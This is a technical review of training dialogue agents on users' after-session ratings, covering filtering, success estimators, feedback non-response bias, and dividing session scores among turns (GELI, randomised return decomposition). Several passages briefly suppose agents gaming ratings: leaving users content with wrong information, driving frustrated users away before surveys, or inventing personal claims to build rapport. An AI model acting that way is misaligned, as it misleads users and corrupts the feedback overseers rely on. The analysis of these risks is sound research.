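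The caller's answer is arguably the better one to train on here, since the agent supplied everything the caller requested. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that callers stray from their instructions in this way at least 20% of the time. The paper attributes this to callers not really needing the information. Somebody who isn't going to the restaurant has little reason to notice a missing address.

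Other wrong answers are mistakes. Su and colleagues found that callers also gave inconsistent answers because they weren't paying attention. People who really need a restaurant might take more care, but they are often unwilling to stay on the line to answer a question that doesn't help them.

### Keeping only the answers that match an objective check

In 2013, Gašić and colleagues introduced an early remedy by training only on dialogues where the caller's answer agreed with the objective check. This removes the call with the forgotten address and any call where the agent did everything in the instructions but the caller carelessly answered no.

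The group kept using this filter for years. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) and *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) both applied it to training with paid callers. In the second study, the agent first learned to imitate recorded dialogues, then trained on 200 filtered dialogues with people. Its success rate, as judged by callers, rose from 94.5% to 98.2%, but with about 110 test calls for each version, that gain could easily be due to chance.

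The filter wastes a lot of calls. In their 2015 experiment, Su and colleagues needed about 850 dialogues to get 500 usable ones, so they discarded about 41%. In the 2016 experiment that introduced the question above, they needed about 700 for the same number and discarded about 29%.

The discarded calls are also not a random sample. Callers often reported success when the objective check showed failure, so the filter removes many calls in which the agent satisfied someone who had asked for less than the instructions required. This may be why, in 2016, only 85% of callers reported success with the filtered policy late in training, compared with 89% to 92% for three other methods.

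Like PARADISE, the filter also depends on knowing what the caller wanted, so it can't work outside an experiment.

### Training a success estimator on simulated callers

In 2015, Su and colleagues replaced the filter with a model that judges success from the dialogue alone. They trained it on conversations between the agent and a simulated caller, a program that picks a goal at random and always asks for everything in it, such as the address. An objective failure therefore means that the agent left out something in the goal, which is what the model should learn to recognise.

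The model is a recurrent neural network that reads a dialogue one turn at a time and keeps a running summary. For each turn, it receives 617 numbers that describe what the caller probably meant, what the agent so far believes the caller wants, what the agent did, and how long the call has lasted. At the end, it outputs a probability that the dialogue succeeded. If this is above 0.5, the dialogue gets the 20 points.

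Trained on 18,000 simulated dialogues, the estimator correctly classified more than 93% of new simulated dialogues. Su and colleagues then used it to train policies with paid callers, without using the callers' instructions or answers in the reward. They compared three of these policies with three trained on filtered answers, using 100 test calls for each policy. Callers reported success in 89.5% of calls with the estimator's policies and 84.9% with the filtered ones, and rated dialogue quality at 3.94 and 3.77 respectively on a scale from 0 to 5. Both differences could be due to chance, but the estimator's policies did at least as well and needed 350 fewer training calls.

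This approach uses the questionnaire only for the final test, not for training. It requires a simulated caller, which is expensive to build and only roughly matches how people behave. The estimator can also learn only the simulation's definition of success. If real callers want something that the simulated ones never ask for, such as a second suggestion, that won't appear in the training data.

### Asking only when the outcome is in doubt

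The 2016 method brings people's answers back but uses fewer of them. The agent and the model that judges its success learn together, and after each call the system follows these steps:

1. **Encode the dialogue.** Calls vary in length, so a neural network converts each one into a list of 64 numbers. The network reads the turns both forwards and backwards and averages what it finds. It learned to do this beforehand by compressing and reconstructing 8,565 recorded dialogues, which needed no success labels.
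2. **Estimate success.** A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an outcome from the outcomes of similar cases, estimates the probability that the caller would report success. It also measures how uncertain the estimate is.
3. **Ask if necessary.** If the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks the caller whether the call succeeded and adds the answer to the model's data. Otherwise, it uses the model's prediction.
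4. **Update the policy.** A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy using the same reward formula, with S set by the caller's answer or the model's prediction.

At the start, the model has no answers to learn from, so the system asks about almost every call. It narrows the range to 0.15–0.85 over the first 50 dialogues.

Similarity between two encoded dialogues d and d′ enters the model through this formula, called a kernel:

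k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first part is large when the two dialogues are close together and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by l. The last part, σₙ², allows for noise and applies only when d and d′ are the same dialogue. It lets two nearly identical calls receive different answers. If nine similar callers said yes and a tenth said no, the model can treat the no as a probable mistake instead of changing its predictions to fit it.

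The model first produces an unbounded score with mean μ and variance σ², then converts it into a probability:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the mean score for a call is 1.5. If the model has been trained on many similar calls and the variance is only 0.25, the probability is 0.91 and the system doesn't ask. If the call is unusual and the variance is 3, the same mean gives a probability of 0.77 and the system asks.

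### Results with the restaurant agent

Su and colleagues compared four ways of deciding whether a call had succeeded, training three policies with each. The table shows how often callers reported success during two stretches of training. Training continued past 500 dialogues with only two of the methods.

| What decided success in training | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's answer, if it matched the objective check | 85.0% | – |
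| Estimator trained on simulated callers | 89.0% | – |
| Caller's answer, right or wrong | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process with selective asking | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The selective system used about 150 answers in its first 500 dialogues, while the policy trained on every answer used all 500. The three selective policies each ran for 850 dialogues and used 454 answers in total, or about 151 per policy, so they must have asked almost nobody after the 500th dialogue. They still did better than the policies that kept using every answer.

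The later gap, 90.9% against 87.1%, is statistically significant. But the reported standard errors are about what 1,050 independent calls would give, and those calls came from only three policies per method, so luck in training could account for part of the difference. Up to 500 dialogues, the two methods performed almost equally well, so the clearest benefit is that the selective system used less than a third of the answers.

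The noise allowance can correct careless answers only if they are scattered among better ones. Forgotten requests are less scattered, because callers who never ask for the address tend to have similar conversations and answer yes, so the model will learn that such calls succeed. That does no harm if the caller didn't want the address, but the model would also learn to treat calls with a wrong address as successful if callers consistently failed to notice the error.

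The success rates in the table also come from callers' answers. A policy that left callers content with incomplete or wrong information would score well both in training and in the final comparison. Researchers could test for this by having someone check the transcripts to see whether the agent gave each caller everything they asked for, and gave it correctly.

The model was also poor at recognising failures. Among the 2,096 dialogues where the system relied on a prediction, callers rated 204 as failures. The model identified only 52% of these, so about 98 failed calls received the 20-point bonus. Its overall accuracy was about 95%, but a model that always predicted success would have been right 90% of the time. Su and colleagues attribute the weakness to the shortage of failures as the policy improved.

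Selective asking makes this kind of mistake hard to correct. The system didn't ask about those 98 calls because it had rated them as successful with high confidence. Asking about a small random sample of the high-confidence cases would add few questions and would expose some of the errors.

For the evaluation, Su and colleagues also collected callers' answers for dialogues in which the system had not requested them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from fewer answers, but not that callers would be more willing to answer if the system asked less often.

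### Response rates in deployed assistants

Open-ended chatbots have no instructions to check against, so a user's score may be the only sign of success. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) describes training on such scores, both directly and through a regression that predicts them from the conversation and a candidate reply. This works only if enough users give a score.

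Recent studies of deployed systems suggest that most don't. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, analysed 12 months of conversations with an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and home repairs. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied a month of customer support at a consumer-goods company, from both an automated assistant and calls with people. Other companies collect reactions to single replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a coding assistant for Google's own developers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, examined heart reactions in the Meta AI chatbot.

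| Study | What users could do | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end | 16.7% of 30,000 conversations |
| Hong and Potteiger | Rate the session or complete a survey afterwards | 6% of 8,880 sessions |
| Chen and colleagues | Give a coding agent one to five stars after each piece of work | About 5% of sessions |
| Nam and colleagues | Click thumbs up or down on a reply | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
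| Han and colleagues | Add a heart to a reply | 0.1% of messages |

The Alexa figure leaves out conversations of fewer than three turns, so it doesn't count people who gave up almost immediately. Nam and colleagues think developers rarely click the buttons because they have little motivation to interrupt their work.

### Who answers, and why it matters

A low response rate is only an inconvenience if the people who answer are like the people who don't. Otherwise it biases the result. Let q be the share of satisfied users, r₁ the share of satisfied users who answer, and r₀ the share of dissatisfied users who answer. The share of positive answers is then:

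q × r₁ / (q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀)

Suppose 80% of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users answer the questionnaire. The company receives 8 positive answers and 20 negative ones, so the agent seems to satisfy only 29% of its users.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that feedback on language models usually overrepresents dissatisfied users, because people are more likely to respond when something breaks. They cite a deployed system where 34% of the feedback was positive but the corrected estimate was 83%. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to answer as satisfied ones. However, the 83% comes from a correction method, so it can't confirm that the correction was right.

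Hong and Potteiger found the opposite bias. They had GPT-4.1 read every support session and predict the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The average prediction was 3.62 for sessions where customers had left a rating and 2.91 for all sessions. The predictions correlated at about 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat, which is high compared with the predictors in the previous section. But researchers can't check the predictions for customers who left no rating, and those are the customers in question. Some of the gap could also come from differences between chats and phone calls. Both researchers work for Dimension Labs, which made the software that produced the predictions and has an interest in showing that surveys miss something.

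In the Alexa study, ratings clustered at 1 and 5, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people mostly respond after a very good or very bad experience. That is plausible, but some people use only the ends of any five-point scale, and there are no ratings from the other conversations to compare with. Users who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05. The overall average could therefore change if more or fewer users finished a task, even if the assistant's help were equally good.

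The direction of the bias probably depends on the product, so a correction that works for one may not work for another. An angry customer may hang up before the survey, while an annoyed developer has a thumbs-down button right next to the bad reply.

### Correcting for people who don't answer

Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic, estimate satisfaction within each topic, and then weight the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of the feedback. This helps if, for example, people who ask about billing answer the questionnaire more often than people who ask for recipes. It isn't enough if satisfied and dissatisfied people within the same topic answer at different rates.

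We can't determine that from the counts alone. In the example above, 8 positive and 20 negative answers came from a population in which 80% were satisfied. The same counts would also arise if only 29% were satisfied and everybody had the same 2.8% chance of answering. Statistical modelling can't distinguish these cases without outside knowledge of who answers.

Morandi and Viswanathan supply this knowledge as rough assumptions about how often positive feedback arrives and how strongly negative feedback outweighs it. They tested the method on a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores standing in for true satisfaction and simulated users who responded selectively. With the assumptions, the estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 points for the plain average and 22 to 33 points for the other versions of their model, which lacked the assumptions.

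They say operators can read the necessary quantities from any feedback channel. But a ratio of 20 negative answers to 8 positive ones fits both cases above, so operators can't tell from the ratio how willing each group is to answer. A company could find out more by choosing a few sessions at random and trying hard to get an answer from each user, perhaps by paying them.

Biased answers can still be useful for comparing agents. If dissatisfied users are always ten times as likely to answer, the agent that satisfies more people will still get the larger share of positive answers. The comparison becomes unreliable when an agent's behaviour affects who responds. If a new policy makes frustrated users leave before the question appears, its average rating will rise, and a learning algorithm that maximises the rating would reinforce the behaviour that drove them away.

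Another option is to fill in the missing answers with annotators' judgements. Ferreira and colleagues asked three annotators to rate 100 conversations from the user's point of view, 20 at each of the five user rating levels. When the ratings were reduced to positive (3 to 5) or negative, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. Calling every conversation positive would have matched the users 60% of the time. The annotators were stricter than the users, with an average rating of 2.7 against 3.0 in this sample. Ferreira and colleagues instead compare the 2.7 with 3.4, the users' average across all rated conversations, which exaggerates how much of the disagreement strictness explains.

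Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for opinions in what developers typed next, such as a complaint that the code still didn't work. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. This gives more data but doesn't remove the bias, since about seven in eight of those turns were negative and most satisfied developers presumably just moved on to the next request.

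### What companies do with the answers

Han and colleagues describe how Meta trained an assistant on the hearts that users gave to individual replies. They labelled each reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 otherwise, so a reply with no reaction counted as a negative example. Because hearts were rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the million training examples. The reward model predicts the chance that a reply will get a heart, and Meta combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version without that reward, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more.

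Counting silence as a no still lets the model learn which replies are more likely to get hearts, but it mixes up how good a reply is with how likely people are to react to that kind of conversation. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. A correct answer to a dull question may get almost none. The model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, which is one reason Meta needed the separate safety reward.

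Session ratings more often serve to monitor a product. Microsoft's *Collecting feedback from users*, a training page for its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, describes an optional one-to-five-star survey at the end of a conversation. The results appear on an analytics page, separately from thumbs ratings of single replies. For negative thumbs ratings, the training page advises agent builders to read users' comments and then update the agent's prompts or information sources. A person therefore interprets the feedback and edits the agent by hand.

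Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes asks users, "How is Claude doing this session?" An earlier version of the documentation listed the options as 1, 2, 3 and dismiss. Organisations can set the probability that the question appears, or turn it off. Asking at random keeps the selection of sessions fair, though users still choose whether to answer.

According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page as of May 2026, the survey records only the rating, not the conversation. Anthropic may then ask separately to look at the transcript, which is uploaded only if the user agrees. Anthropic states that it can't train its models on the survey responses or on transcripts shared this way. Most of the ratings also arrive without the trajectory that led to them. These ratings could help Anthropic notice that users are less happy after an update, but a learning algorithm couldn't connect them to the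 agent's actions.

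## Dividing one session score among many actions

A rating is one number for everything the agent did, even when it comes with the full trajectory. In a restaurant call of five or six turns, there are only a few candidates for what went right or wrong. In a half-hour conversation, a speaker may take about 160 turns. If every turn contributed equally and independently to the listener's rating, each would account for about 0.6% of the variation in that rating. Training requires working out which turns helped, a problem called credit assignment.

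The simplest approach gives every turn the same credit. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calculates the credit for one attempt as:

(score of this attempt − average score of all attempts) / standard deviation of the scores

The algorithm applies this number to every word the agent wrote in the attempt, so a reply that confused the user gets the same credit as the later reply that cleared up the confusion. If all the attempts get the same score, the credit is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

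Equal credit can work given a lot of conversations, because a helpful kind of reply will appear more often in the highly rated ones. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains agents for social situations, describes training on one score per episode as unstable and inefficient, because single utterances are only weakly correlated with final success.

GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point. A simulated user can provide them, but a person can't have the same first conversation repeatedly. Comparing alternative replies at every turn is harder still, since each reply leads to a different conversation. *MICA* (2026), which trains agents for emotional support, notes that the number of branches grows exponentially. Two possible replies at each of 20 turns would produce more than a million conversations.

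Researchers whose only data are finished conversations and questionnaire answers can instead train a reward model to split each session's score among its turns. The reward model can then score individual replies, as standard RLHF for language models requires.

### Making the shares add up

The usual method assumes that the session score is the sum of a reward for each turn. It trains the reward model to minimise this loss:

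L_global = average over conversations of [R − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]²

R is the person's score, aₜ is the agent's reply at turn t, and sₜ is the conversation up to that point. Suppose someone talks to an agent about a new job and gives the conversation 8 out of 10. The agent took four turns:

| Agent's turn | Share at first | Share after one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Says hello | 1 | 1.5 |
| Asks what the person likes about the job | 3 | 3.5 |
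| Replies "Mm, okay" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Returns to something the person mentioned earlier | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **6** | **8** |

The first total is 2 points too low, so the loss is 4. Raising any of the four turns' shares reduces the loss at the same rate, so the correction adds 0.5 to each, and "Mm, okay" gains as much as the question about the job.

The loss is now zero, but it would also be zero if each turn got 2 points, if the greeting got all 8, or if the four turns got 20, −20, 4 and 4.

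A reward model can learn the values of different kinds of reply only if the mix of replies varies between conversations. Suppose there are two kinds of reply, questions worth *q* and fillers worth *f*. A conversation with three questions and one filler scores 8, and one with one question and three fillers scores 4. Then 3q + f = 8 and q + 3f = 4, so a question is worth 2.5 and a filler 0.5. But if every conversation had two of each and scored 6, we could infer only that q + f = 3, which would fit questions being worth 3 and fillers 0, or the reverse.

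In real conversations, session scores rarely determine each reply's share, because hardly any reply occurs twice in the same context. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer totals than steps to divide them among. A reward model can fit the totals well and still divide them in a way that is useless for training.

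### Randomised return decomposition

Calculating the loss normally requires the model to process every step of a trajectory. Ren and colleagues' method reduces this computation by picking K of the T steps at random, adding up their shares and multiplying by T/K to estimate the total.

In the example, the corrected shares are 1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. If the method picks two turns and doubles their sum, it gets 10 when the pair includes the question and 6 when it doesn't. The average is 8, the correct total, but every estimate is off by 2 points, so the average squared error is 4. With four equal shares of 2, every estimate would be 8.

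The method therefore favours equal shares. Ren and colleagues proved that its loss is:

L_global + average of [T² × Var(r) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))]

Var(r) is the variance of the shares within one trajectory. In the example it is 0.75, so the added term is 16 × 0.75 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 4, which matches the error above. The term is zero when K equals T and largest when K is 1. When K is 1 and all trajectories are equally long, the best solution gives each step the average of R/T over the trajectories that contain it.

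This preference for equal shares rules out extreme divisions such as 20 and −20. It improved results on simulated robot tasks, where a measure such as distance covered really is a sum over steps. But it doesn't indicate which turns deserve more credit, and the agent can learn only from differences between turns.

### GELI: using the listener's face

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) added such evidence from video. Its method, GELI, is named for "global explicit" feedback, which is the questionnaire score, and "local implicit" feedback, which is the listener's facial expression after each utterance. The conference version is titled *Global Reward to Local Rewards*.

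The conversations came from *The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1,656 recorded video chats between strangers, averaging 31 minutes. People in the United States received about $15 to talk for at least 25 minutes, as if they had just met at a social event, and then completed a long survey. Lee and colleagues used one survey item, which asked how positive or negative the person had felt during the conversation overall.

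For the local signal, an image classifier labelled the listener's expression in two-second windows. The target for an utterance is 1 if the listener looked happy and 0 otherwise:

L_local = average over utterances of [target − r(sₜ, aₜ)]²

GELI combines the two losses, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

L = λ × L_global + (1 − λ) × L_local

For the global part, Lee and colleagues used randomised return decomposition. If the person in the job conversation smiled only after the fourth turn, the local part would favour giving that turn a larger share than the others. The targets are also about the right size for these data. Judging by the published distribution, people's scores averaged roughly 78 out of 100, or about 0.5 per turn over 160 turns.

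The reward model takes only text as input, but its training signal comes from video of the listeners. It learns which kinds of remarks tend to make them smile, so it can later score an agent's replies without a camera.

### What the errors mean

Lee and colleagues trained the reward models on 500 conversations and tested them on 50 others. The second column below gives the squared error in predicting the session score. The share of variation explained is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the mean. The last column shows how much more reward each model gave to utterances that made the listener look happy than to other utterances.

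| Method | Squared error | Variation explained | Extra reward for happy reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the mean | 245.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Equal sharing | 394.0 | Worse than the mean | 0.008 |
| RUDDER, which credits each step with the change in predicted score | 285.7 | Worse than the mean | 0.003 |
| Randomised return decomposition | 172.2 | 30% | 0.007 |
| Faces only | 1,546.2 | Worse than the mean | 0.256 |
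| GELI | 176.9 | 28% | 0.063 |

GELI's typical error is about 13 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 16 for guessing the mean. This is a real improvement for a model that uses only text, but 50 conversations are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of variation explained could plausibly be from about 9% to 50%. The difference between 172 and 177 is negligible.

A low error on the total doesn't show that the division is right, because moving points from one turn to another leaves the total unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that randomised return decomposition on its own had the lowest error on the total but gave nearly every utterance a similar reward. The variance of its rewards was 0.023, compared with 0.078 for GELI.

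Lee and colleagues also checked whether the text of an utterance helps predict the listener's expression. Annotators read the conversation so far and judged whether the next utterance would make the listener feel positive. Their average judgement was 0.087 higher for utterances that had produced a happy expression. The difference was small but statistically significant, so smiles are related to what people say, but they probably also depend a lot on tone, politeness or who the listener is.

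### Training a language model on the divided score

Lee and colleagues then trained LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using each reward model in turn. To compare the results, they showed crowd workers excerpts from the recorded conversations with six possible next replies. The workers ticked every reply that met a criterion, such as being likely to make the other person feel positive. The table shows the percentage of replies ticked for three of the eight criteria:

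| Source of the reply | Makes the user feel positive | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the recording | 16 | 17 | 85 |
| LLaMA-2 without this training | 27 | 28 | 80 |
| Trained on the divided score only | 16 | 11 | 69 |
| Trained on faces only | 25 | 26 | 90 |
| Trained with GELI | 44 | 42 | 81 |

GELI did best on six of the eight criteria. Training on the score alone made the model worse than the original on all eight. One reply from the model trained this way began "Absolutely, I, like, totally get it, um" and continued in the same style. When a reward model gives nearly every reply a similar score, small quirks in its scoring can determine what training reinforces. Lee and colleagues' training code also normalised the rewards, which probably magnified those quirks.

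The low ratings for the real people's replies cast some doubt on the evaluation. Their conversation partners had mostly enjoyed talking with them, yet the crowd workers ticked the real people's replies less often than LLaMA-2's. Many real turns are fragments such as "Uh huh. Yeah", which may be what a speaker wants to hear halfway through a story but look poor beside a chatbot's full sentence. The crowd workers read a single reply, while the person who gave the survey score had taken part in the conversation for half an hour.

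Nobody had a whole conversation with the trained agents and then answered the survey item. The experiment therefore shows that a reward derived partly from questionnaires can produce replies that readers like, but it doesn't show whether the agents would get more favorable questionnaire answers.

### Asking a language model to divide the score

GELI depends on a hand-written rule that a happy face is worth 1 and any other face 0. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces that rule with the judgement of a language model, o3-mini. The model receives the transcript and the listener's final score, with instructions to divide the score among the other speaker's utterances. Shares can be negative, but they must add up to the score.

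In a second version, the prompt also describes the listener's behaviour in words, based on measurements of pitch, loudness, gaze, nodding, smiling and facial emotion. A small text-only model then learns to predict o3-mini's shares, and its predictions are the reward for training LLaMA-2.

The reported squared error on the session score is about 24 for both versions, but o3-mini was told the score it had to divide. The low error probably shows mostly that it could follow the instruction to make the shares add up, so it isn't comparable with the 177 for GELI. An error of 24 would mean explaining 90% of the variation, and a model is unlikely to learn enough about a stranger's feelings from a transcript to do that, particularly since people's ratings are noisy.

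For the human evaluation, crowd workers again ticked replies to excerpts, this time choosing among eight. Some excerpts came from the same collection of video chats and others from ESConv, a set of emotional-support conversations between people:

| Training of LLaMA-2 | Video chats: positive | Video chats: talk again | Support: positive | Support: talk again | Support: makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
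| None | 22 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 92 |
| Divided score only | 2 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 62 |
| GELI | 26 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 92 |
| o3-mini, transcript only | 25 | 20 | 35 | 31 | 83 |
| o3-mini, transcript and behaviour | 23 | 21 | 36 | 40 | 77 |

On the video chats, the best model was one of the two new versions for six of the nine criteria, but the original GELI still led on positivity, emotional connection and willingness to talk again. The new version that included the listener's behaviour was barely ahead of the untrained model on positivity, the criterion closest to the survey item.

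The gains were larger on emotional support, where the version with the listener's behaviour more than doubled the share of replies that readers found positive. However, the share that made sense fell from 92% to 77%.

The listener's behaviour also had little effect on the rewards. The extra reward for utterances that made the listener look happy was 0.012 with the descriptions and −0.001 without them, compared with 0.063 for GELI. Yet readers liked the resulting agents about equally well on the video chats. Either a good division doesn't need to follow smiles closely, or ticking single replies is too crude a test to distinguish good divisions from bad.

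### One training run per method

Each model in both papers was trained only once, so random variation between training runs could explain some of the differences. The results show that one GELI-trained model beat one model trained on faces alone, but they don't establish that GELI is the better method.

The second paper partially replicates the first, with weaker results. In the video chats, GELI's advantage over the untrained model on positivity fell from 18 percentage points in 2024 to 4 in 2025. Absolute percentages varied even more. On SODA, a collection of machine-written conversations, readers judged 70% of the untrained model's replies positive in the first study and 3% in the second. Readers could select as many replies as they liked, so the percentages depend heavily on who the readers were and which other replies they saw, and only comparisons within the same study are very informative.

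*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* acknowledges that small changes to the wording of o3-mini's prompt can also change the shares considerably. If two reasonable prompts divide the same score differently, at least one of the divisions is wrong. An easy way to find out how often this happens would be to run several prompts and compare the shares.

### From human strangers to AI agents

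The survey respondents had all talked to another person, and they may want something different from an AI agent. Saying "I moved to New York last year too" creates a connection between strangers, but an agent that says it is making it up. A reward model trained on conversations between people can't distinguish the two cases, because the words are identical.

The volunteers were also unusual. About 15,000 people completed the first survey, but only about 3,500 went on to have a conversation and provide usable recordings. Reece and colleagues suggest that the most distinctive thing about them may be their willingness to talk to strangers online. Only 2.2% of the scores were below 50, so 500 training conversations would contain about 11 such scores, which is very little data for learning what spoils a conversation.

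Facial expressions also have limits. Reece and colleagues warn that the people who labelled the classifier's training images often disagreed, and that the classifier was never adapted to video calls. They found that people whose partners rated them as good conversationalists looked happy slightly more often while listening, by 3.5 percentage points. This difference came largely from the men and was not significant among the women. It also reflects how smiling listeners come across to the speaker, while GELI depends on smiles indicating how the listener feels. A more direct test would check whether people who smiled more also reported more positive feelings.

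### Does a conversation's score add up?

The loss assumes that a session score is a sum of shares from each turn, which is doubtful for people's feelings. Conversations in the collection average 320 turns across both speakers, with a standard deviation of 92. If every turn were worth the average share, a conversation one standard deviation longer than average would score about 101, above the scale's maximum of 100. A reward model can compensate by assigning lower shares to turns in long conversations, but then the shares partly measure length.

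Some of the score doesn't depend on the partner. People who arrive in a good mood will probably report more positive feelings whatever the other person says, and the loss still assigns those points to utterances. Reece and colleagues asked about mood before and after each conversation, so researchers could estimate the effect of initial mood and remove it before dividing the rest of the score. About a third of the participants had three or more conversations, which would also help identify people who always give high scores.

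Longer pauses before a reply were also associated with lower enjoyment for the partner, but a model that reads only text can attribute the score only to the words.

The order of the turns may also affect the score. O'Nell, Sanchez and Finn (2026) analysed the same video chats in *Pink noise in dyads' semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment*. They measured how similar in meaning each turn was to the one before it, and how that similarity rose and fell. In the pattern called pink noise, partners stay close to one subject for a while, move apart when somebody introduces something new, and come together again. These shifts happen over both short and long stretches.

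Conversations with more of this pattern were more enjoyable, but the correlation was only 0.11, so the pattern explained about 1% of the variation in enjoyment. It explained nothing further once O'Nell and colleagues included a full set of simpler measures of how similarity changes over time. In GELI, a turn's share of the score also depends on the conversation before it, so the sum can partly reflect order. These results are a reason to be cautious about adding up turns, but the effects of length and mood seem to be bigger problems.

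### Other sources of turn-level credit in 2026

Several papers from 2026 combine a score for the whole session with separate evidence about each turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* takes this evidence from the user's next message. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* has a language model score each turn of a customer-service conversation against written principles, such as empathy and compliance with company rules. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* trains sales agents with simple rules that penalise repetition and check length and tone.

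*EIBench* (2026) uses a simulated user whose emotional state changes after every reply. The agent earns a reward for each improvement and another for the user's final state. This suits conversations in which the agent upsets the user and then makes amends, because the two turns get different credit despite sharing the final result.

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) divides the final result among an agent's turns without using a user's reactions. The agent's model calculates how likely its own words were, once with a description of a useful skill in the prompt and once without. The differences are added up over each turn and used as evidence to update a running belief. Changes in that belief determine how much of the final credit each turn receives. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 89.1% success and beat standard GRPO.

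Li's method can make a turn's credit larger or smaller but can't change its sign. If a designer used it with questionnaire scores, a good reply in a badly rated conversation would still count against the agent, though less than a bad one. This protects against trusting the turn-level evidence too much, but it also prevents the agent from learning to repeat the good replies in those conversations.

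These methods don't have to infer everything from a total, but they don't show whether a person's score can be divided correctly among actions. In the experiments with simulated users and household tasks, software determines the final result, so researchers can run as many sessions as they need. A questionnaire gives a designer one answer per session, and no program tracks the respondent's feelings.

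### Checking a division against people

In one of the video chats, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. GELI and the transcript-only version of o3-mini treated the question as neutral or slightly positive, since it shows interest. When given descriptions of the listener's behaviour, o3-mini gave the question a clearly negative share of the session score. The listener may well have been uncomfortable, but nobody asked them about that moment. Both divisions are plausible and consistent with the session score.

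Wang and colleagues already have users' satisfaction ratings for single replies from an assistant. If the same users also rated the whole session, researchers could test a reward model by giving it only the session scores and checking whether the share it assigned to each reply matched the user's rating of that reply. The users' ratings would contain errors too, but they would be independent of how the model divided the score.

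An experiment could prove that a reply caused a higher session score, which those judgements could not. Because the agent is software, researchers can have it choose at random between two replies at a given point and compare the session scores. If the scores vary as much as they did in the video chats, detecting a 2-point effect would take nearly 1,000 conversations with each reply. That is far too many to run for every turn, but researchers could test a few common choices, such as whether to ask a follow-up question, and check whether the reward model had predicted the difference.

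## What answers given afterwards leave out or distort

A session score can be wrong because people answer from memory, often before they know how things turned out, and have to guess what the question means. An agent trained on a wrong score can learn the wrong thing even if a reward model divides that score perfectly among the agent's actions.

### What people remember of a session

The best evidence on how people sum up an experience from memory predates AI agents. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it involved more pain in total.

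Psychologists have described two effects that distort how people rate an experience afterwards. In the peak-end effect, the rating roughly follows the average of the most intense moment and the last one. In duration neglect, the length of the experience hardly affects the rating. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found both in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, where patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings followed the worst moment and the last few minutes, but not the length of the procedure, which ranged from a few minutes to about an hour.

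Suppose a player's annoyance with a kitchen partner, from 0 to 10, changes over six ten-second stretches of a round:

| Partner | Annoyance in each stretch | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks early, then improves | 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Blocks once, at the end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 6 |

The second partner caused a third of the annoyance, but the peak-end rule predicts that the player will remember it as twice as annoying. If people answer this way, a session's score isn't the sum of scores for its turns, and methods that treat it as a sum will assign too little blame to mistakes in the middle.

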